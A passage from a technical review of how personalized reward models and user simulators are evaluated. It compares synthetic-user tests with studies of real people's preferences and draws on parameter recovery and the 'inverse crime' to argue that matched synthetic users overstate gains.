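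For a direct test, researchers could fit P-DPO to the participants' real choices and use the fitted model to generate artificial ones. They could then train new individual and pooled models on the artificial choices and compare the gain with the one PRISM-X found. If the gain were much larger for the artificial users, the match between their choices and P-DPO's structure would be a likely reason, because the number of people and the amount of data would be the same.

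### Tests of newer simulators

GPT-4o was an old model by the time PRISM-X appeared, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues say their copies do not represent the best that simulation can achieve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both played customers with assigned goals, such as booking a flight, and dealt with the same AI customer-service agent. A combined index from 0 to 100 measured how closely the simulators matched people in how they conversed, how often the agent succeeded and how they rated the agent.

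Different groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with one another. GPT-4o scored 71.2, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer models were only slightly closer to people. Simulators also made tasks easier for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. But the index mostly compares populations, so a simulator could score well without predicting what any particular person likes.

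Other recent tests also focus on how users behave in conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that one of them, RealUserSim, studies "how users communicate rather than what they decide". *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini both to simulate users and to judge which of two simulations was closer to the real user. The researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 100 pairs of simulated conversations. They agreed 80.5% of the time when the judge's scores differed by one point and 97.4% of the time when the scores differed by at least three. This suggests the judge can pick the more realistic simulation, but even that simulation may have different preferences from the person it imitates.

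### Human judgements of personalized responses

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (June 2026) tests newer models on a task closer to the one in PRISM-X. It divides personalization into three stages and collects human judgements at each one.

In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted lasting facts about users and their preferences from their past conversations. Annotators checked 1,983 of these attributes from 47 real users and 30 synthetic ones. They found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations. Among the attributes they were unsure about, the most common problem was overgeneralization. For example, the model concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French. Synthetic users make this stage look easier than it is, perhaps because their creators gave them clear traits for a model to find.

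The second stage tested whether models could tell which attributes mattered for a new prompt. Each annotator considered about 20% of the attributes relevant, while the five language models selected 40% to 60%. Agreement was higher among the models than among the annotators, so agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right about people.

In the third stage, each of the five models wrote one response using only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant, and one without any attributes. Three annotators then compared the two. They judged 54.6% of the personalized responses to be no better than the generic ones. Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five, averaged only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. As judges, the models all rated the personalized responses higher than the annotators did.

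Because the annotators were not the users, this is weaker evidence than PRISM-X about whether personalization pleases the person it is meant for. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. The best AI judge correlated with human ratings at about 0.37, so some of its apparent failure comes from disagreement between people. The inflated scores are a clearer problem, because random disagreement would not push them all in one direction.

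One cause may be that some models give higher scores to phrases they often use themselves. Models that more often wrote phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning" also tended to score responses containing them higher. The correlation was 0.90, though across only five models. Human annotators were almost indifferent to such phrases. A test that uses the same model both to write personalized responses and to play the user can therefore reward a visible sign of personalization that people don't value.

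### Training on synthetic and real responses

Simulators can also look better on synthetic data than on real data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe an experiment from the development of HumanLM, a language model trained to imitate particular users. They trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement-learning method and computing power. The reward measured how similar each generated response was to the one in the data. It rose steadily for the synthetic responses but barely moved for the real ones.

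To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable responses from real participants and from GPT-4o-mini were to Qwen3-8B, an open language model. GPT-4o-mini's responses were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while real responses were less predictable and varied much more. Wu and Khatua infer that language models produce similar text, so a model trained on another model's responses mostly learns to stay within a range it already covers. Matched users pose a similar problem, because the learner and the source of the data share a structure that people may lack.

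The experiment compares progress during training, so it doesn't establish how badly the model trained on synthetic responses would imitate real users. Real responses may also be harder to predict simply because the same person could reply to a post in many different ways, and the data contains only one of them.

Training on real responses can still improve a simulator when the reward suits them better. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for capturing a user's stance, emotions and other underlying states instead of only the wording. In tests on public data from about 26,000 users, another language model judged how well its responses matched the real ones. The trained model averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the model it started from.

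They also had 111 people each write a response to a Reddit post and compare it with responses from three simulators. About 56% rated HumanLM's response as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative. Training on real people improved the imitation, but two people who would write similar Reddit comments may still want different responses from an AI model.

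## What the tests have in common and what each can show

In each of the synthetic tests, someone decided how the users would differ, and a method then had to find those differences. The table compares these tests with the ones that used real people.

| Test | What the method assumes | Where the users came from | Match | Agreed pairs removed? | Did people judge by their own taste? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
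| *Personalized Soups* | Three named dimensions, known in advance | All eight combinations of those dimensions | Same dimensions and options; deliberate | Not applicable, since the models wrote new responses | Almost certainly not |
| VPL on UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | A latent vector inferred from a few choices | Two or four types, each following one GPT-4 score | Family only; deliberate | Yes | No |
| PAL's simulation | Ideal points mixed from K prototypes | PAL's own formula | Family, and in some runs number of types; deliberate | No | No |
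| P-DPO on summaries relabelled by length | A vector for each user | 70% always pick the longer summary, 30% the shorter | Family only; deliberate | No need, since the groups always disagree | No |
| PAL on the same summaries | Mixtures of two prototypes | The same two groups | Family and number of types; inherited | No need | No |
| PReF and LoRe on PersonalLLM | Weighted sums of learned base functions | Weighted sums of ten reward models | Family only; accidental | No | No |
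| PReF on Attributes | Weighted sums of eight base functions | GPT-4o playing users who want two traits | Close to the family and number of dimensions; deliberate | No | No |
| PReF with volunteers | The same base functions | 28 students and researchers | None built in | No | Yes |
| PersonalRewardBench | Depends on the method | Recorded choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM | None built in | Partly, using language models' verdicts | Yes |
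| PRISM-X | P-DPO's user vectors | 530 returning PRISM participants | None built in | No | Yes |

### Deliberate, inherited and accidental matches

Poddar and colleagues deliberately matched their users to VPL, but only loosely, to test whether its encoder could tell users apart. Chen and colleagues also deliberately matched their simulated users to PAL, but much more closely, because they generated the users' choices with PAL's own formula. Readers of either paper can see the match in the description of the data.

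A match between the synthetic users and the method is harder to notice when the data come from an earlier study. Li and colleagues chose the length rule for reasons unrelated to PAL. When Chen and colleagues reused the data, they gave PAL two prototypes, one for each group.

PReF matches PersonalLLM by accident, because the two research groups chose weighted sums for different reasons. Accidental matches are probably the easiest to miss.

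What a score shows depends on how much of the users' structure the method received in advance, not on how the match between users and method arose. PAL would have been just as accurate on the summaries if Chen and colleagues had invented the length rule themselves.

### Diagnostic and outcome measures

A test with human judges can still be a diagnostic measure, which shows whether a method works as designed, rather than an outcome measure, which shows whether it serves real users better. The crowdworkers in *Personalized Soups* applied preferences assigned to them, so their verdicts are diagnostic. PRISM-X measured outcomes because its participants judged by their own preferences.

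Accuracy on real people's recorded choices, as in PersonalRewardBench, falls between the two. It tests a method's assumptions against real preferences, but the model only has to choose between two existing responses. A language model trained to maximize the same scores might write something nobody wants. For example, a person who nearly always picked the shorter of two summaries would still not want the blank ones P-DPO produced.

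The distinction also helps readers avoid criticizing a method unfairly. P-DPO may work as designed but have found little to learn in five conversations per person, so its small gain in PRISM-X doesn't show that its user vectors are broken. Li and colleagues' synthetic test makes a simple programming error an unlikely explanation.

### What matched users are good for

*Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* points out that experimenters know exactly which values produced the choices in simulated data, which they never know with real participants. If a personalized model predicts a real person's choices badly, the person may be inconsistent, the earlier choices may reveal too little, or the model may be wrong about how people differ. An experimenter who has built the users can remove these causes one at a time, as Poddar and colleagues did by training VPL on a single type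 of user, and Eldagla and colleagues did by planting an artificial preference in PRISM's data.

Failure on matched users is also strong evidence against a method. If a model can't recover two types when there are exactly two, it has little chance with thousands of people who differ in unknown ways. A good method can still fail, either because the synthetic test is harder than reality in some respects or because the training settings are unsuitable. For example, users who disagree on every pair give a model no shared preferences to learn from. But a developer should at least be able to explain the failure before trying the method on people.

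### Parameter recovery

Psychologists who fit mathematical models to behaviour call this kind of test parameter recovery. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes how researchers simulate choices with known parameter values, fit the model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the true values.

In their example, an artificial player chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one of which pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. One parameter sets how quickly the player learns from each payout. Another, β, sets how consistently the player picks the machine that seems better. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players and estimated both parameters from their choices. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values, but were most accurate when β was between 1 and 10. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers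 to simulate values in the range found in real people. Most tests of personalized reward models go against this advice by using perfectly consistent users, which correspond to an infinite β.

Wilson and Collins also simulated players who favored one side regardless of the payouts. When they fitted the original model, which had no term for this habit, it recovered the other two parameters much less accurately. Adding the term fixed the problem. A personalized reward model could go wrong in the same way, for instance by mistaking a habit of picking the last response shown for a preference about the responses themselves. A matched population can't reveal this kind of error, because its users have no habits that the model leaves out.

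Psychologists draw a modest conclusion from a successful recovery. Wilson and Collins call success a "best-case scenario" because the process behind human behaviour is almost certainly more complicated than the model. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* treats recovery as a check that results are self-consistent, whether or not the model reflects reality. A failed recovery suggests a bug in the code or too little data.

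Wilson and Collins's use of recovery differs from personalized alignment mainly in where the test comes in the research. They put it before the experiment, to prepare for analyzing what people actually do. In the VPL and SPL papers, the scores on synthetic users are the main result of the language experiments.

### The inverse crime

Researchers who work on inverse problems try to infer a hidden cause from measurements, such as the structure inside a body from voltages at electrodes on its surface. They often test a solution method on simulated measurements. If the same model both generates and interprets those measurements, they call this an "inverse crime". David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term in a textbook, where they warn that the simulation should have "no connection to the inverse solver".

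*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of electrical imaging methods, accepts the inverse crime, using the same model to simulate data and to reconstruct from it, as a natural first test. A program that fails this test has something wrong with it. After that, the review says, the best practice is to simulate with an independent model, or at least on a different and much finer grid. The University of Helsinki's *1D convolution*, a textbook chapter, also recommends simulated data for finding faults in new code, but calls studies that commit the inverse crime "inconclusive at best".

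In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin (2004) defends the practice with the example of locating a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Because a wave repeats, mirrors half a wavelength apart produce the same reflection. The solver therefore returns infinitely many positions even though its model is exactly right, and finding the true one requires a measurement at a second frequency. Matched users can expose the same kind of ambiguity, as they did with some of VPL's survey questions, and the remedy there is to ask a different question.

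Wirgin's other argument is less convincing. Suppose the true relation between a hidden quantity φ and the measurement is a₁φ + a₂φ², but the solver leaves out the squared term. Its estimate is then too large or too small by a fraction

|a₂ / a₁| · φ

of the true value. If a₂ is half of a₁ and φ is 0.4, the error is 20%. Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants accurate answers shouldn't choose a solver unconnected to the simulation. But with real data, nobody can choose the process that produced the measurements. The 20% error is exactly what a developer needs to know about, and a matched test sets it to zero. The formula does support a weaker point, which is that a slightly wrong model can still be good enough when the missing term is small.

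Machine-learning researchers have also defended the practice. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that it arguably commits the inverse crime, because the same process blurred and shrank the training and test images. It argues that because it compares training objectives under equal conditions, a different process might lower every score but should not change their ranking. The ranking did stay the same when the researchers varied the blur.

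This defence works for comparing two versions of a method that fit the test users equally well, such as VPL with and without an added training term, but not for comparing a personalized model with a pooled one, or PReF with PAL on PersonalLLM. In those comparisons one method fits the test users better, so a different set of users could change which one scores higher.

### The missing premise

The step from synthetic users to real ones can be written as an argument, where F stands for the structure a method assumes:

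1. The method recovers the preferences of users who differ in form F.
2. Real users differ in their preferences.
3. Therefore, the method serves real users better than a pooled model does.

Few researchers state this argument outright, and Poddar and colleagues say that realistic data is lacking. But readers need to accept something like this argument to treat a high score on synthetic users as evidence that a method will work for real ones.

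The conclusion doesn't follow, although both premises are well supported. The synthetic tests provide evidence for the first, and PRISM participants who disagreed about responses to nearly identical prompts provide evidence for the second. If everyone wanted long responses on subjects they were learning and short ones on subjects they knew well, people would often disagree about length because they know different things. A simple weighted-sum method might give each person a single weight for length. If half of each person's questions concerned subjects they were learning, the best weight would be zero, and the method would have learned nothing about any of them. It could pass every test on users with fixed tastes for length and still be no better than a pooled model for these people.

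The missing premise is that real differences between people have form F, or are close enough to it that personalization still helps despite the mismatch. The differences must also be large compared with the inconsistency in each person's own choices, and the method must be able to learn them from the number of choices people are willing to make.

Evidence for the missing premise has to come from real choices. For example, a study could show that a model of form F predicts held-out choices better than the same model without user information, and at least as well as models that assume other forms. But this only ranks the candidates, and all of them may be poor. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating choices from the fitted model and checking that they reproduce patterns in the real data. They describe a case in which a model that repeats earlier choices fitted better than one that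 responds to rewards, even though the repeating model could never learn that a good option had turned bad.

A developer of personalized reward models could do the same with Reddit TL;DR, where several workers judged the same pairs. Form F would be missing something important if the fitted users disagreed much less often than the workers, or if workers who agreed about one subject disagreed about another while the fitted users didn't. The existing evidence is mixed. Eldagla and colleagues found that their model's personal part added nothing on real choices, while PAT's personal weights helped on images, though the reservation about repeated images applies.

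### Checks that separate the two measures

The most direct check is to generate users from a structure that the method doesn't assume. *AdjointFlow* (2026) applies this kind of check to an inverse problem, training its method on waves simulated with one numerical scheme and testing it on waves from less accurate schemes. The measurements differed by up to 10%, but the adjoints, a quantity computed from them, hardly changed. A new generator can therefore still be an easy test. For personalization, the new users should differ in something the method relies on, such as whether their tastes stay the same across subjects.

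Psychologists go further and test every model on data from every other model. Wilson and Collins simulated 100 data sets from each of five models of the slot-machine player and recorded which model fitted each data set best. When the simulated players were noisy, the method identified the most complicated model only 30% of the time. It always recognized players who pressed buttons at random, but noisy learners also look random, so only 54% of the data sets that the random model fitted best had come from that model. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports that every model fitted its own data best in the same kind of check.

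For personalized reward models, researchers could generate users from prototypes, from weighted sums and from tastes that depend on the subject, then fit every method and a pooled model to each population. It would count against a method if it lost its lead whenever the users came from a plausible rival structure. A method that did well on all the populations would be good for users, but its success on real people would then be little evidence of which structure they have. Eldagla and colleagues ran part of this check when they tested LoRe on personas with negative weights, where the version with one base function failed.

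Researchers can also vary the disagreement rate and the number of types. The raw gain necessarily falls as users become more alike, so the share of the possible gain that a method achieves is a better measure. With two equally common, perfectly consistent types, the possible gain over the pooled model is 50 points if they always disagree and 10 points if they disagree on a fifth of pairs. A method that gained 45 points in the first case and 9 in the second would achieve 90% of the possible gain in both. If it gained only 2 points in the second case, its share would drop to 20%, and its success would depend on disagreements being common. By the published figures of Bose and colleagues, LoRe's share fell as PersonalLLM's users became more alike.

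The choices should also include realistic errors. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people answer less consistently when they have no strong attitude to a subject, and may also do so when two responses are nearly the same. Flipping a random quarter of the labels, as Kim and Kim did, does not reproduce this pattern. Letting users choose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities would at least concentrate the errors on close comparisons. If users all agree, personalization should produce no gain, and a method that did worse than the pooled model would be fitting differences that don't exist. VPL did no worse than the pooled model in this test.

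Shuffling user identities checks whether a gain depends on knowing the person. Researchers can randomly reassign the training choices to different users and retrain the model, or keep the model and give it another user's vector at test time. A method that does just as well with the wrong identities hasn't learned anything useful about individuals. Eldagla and colleagues made the test-time swap, and it mattered for synthetic personas but not for real people. A large loss from the swap is harder to interpret, because the wrong description may itself cause part of it. The check also requires keeping all the pairs from one conversation together, in either the training data or the test data.

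Comparing a personalized model with a pooled model trained on the same data tests whether personalization adds anything to what people have in common. Ideally, the two models have the same base model, number of parameters and training objective, and differ only in the user information. If the personalized model's lead is within the margin of error, that counts against the method at that amount of data. Dong and colleagues made this comparison on Reddit TL;DR, and PRISM-X made it with people judging new responses.

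Finally, researchers can test the method on real people whose data was not used in training. These people should supply only as many choices as an ordinary user would, then judge responses written for them. If they liked these no better than the pooled model's responses, the method would have failed on the measure that matters most, however well it did on synthetic users. PReF's study had new people judge the responses but did not include a pooled model. PRISM-X included a pooled model and had people judge the responses, but all its participants had supplied training data. A study in which new people compared responses written for them with a pooled model's would be stronger than either.

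### Mixing human and simulated labels

A possible compromise is to simulate most of the choices with a language model and ask people about the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a way to decide whom to ask.

WAPA starts with a small model's estimate of the probability that each person prefers one response to another. For each person, the quality of these labels is one minus their average squared error, and a label obtained from the person counts as having no error. Three larger models estimate where the small model is likely to be wrong. WAPA then repeatedly picks the question with the greatest estimated benefit, roughly

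expected error removed × w × (q + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where w is a weight that developers can raise for a group they want to favor, q is the current quality of that person's labels, and ρ sets how strongly to favor people whom the simulation represents badly. With ρ at −5, a person with a quality of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with 0.87, other things being equal.

Ding and colleagues report that "human" labels for 20% of comparisons achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from labeling all of them. These labels came from Roleplay, a dataset of synthetic personas whose preferences were supplied by a language model, not by humans. The experiment therefore replaced a fifth of one model's predictions with another model's labels, then tested the trained model on more labels from the same source. The full improvement was also small. WAPA led a rival selection method by 0.3 to 0.5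 points on the 100-point quality scale, which implies that the full improvement was at most about 3 points.

Thirteen people did rank responses from the trained models, but they judged how well each response suited a written persona. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly measure how satisfied the represented people would be, and they call for evaluation by those people.

Ding and colleagues used real answers only in a separate experiment with 3,130 American respondents to the OpinionQA survey. They measured label quality but trained no model. With 20% real answers and equal weight for everyone, WAPA's way of choosing questions gave an average quality about 3.5 points higher than the best competing method.

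Before any real answers replaced them, the simulated labels had a quality of 42% to 44%, compared with 81% to 82% for the main Roleplay collections. The survey questions had three to five options, and giving every option the same probability would score 60% to 67% by the paper's formula, so the small model's guesses about real people were worse than equal probabilities. Even with a fifth of the answers replaced, WAPA's mixture stayed just below 60%, while real answers to a random fifth of the questions and equal probabilities for the rest would have scored at least 68%. A larger or less overconfident simulator might do better, but the Roleplay results alone would not have revealed the problem.
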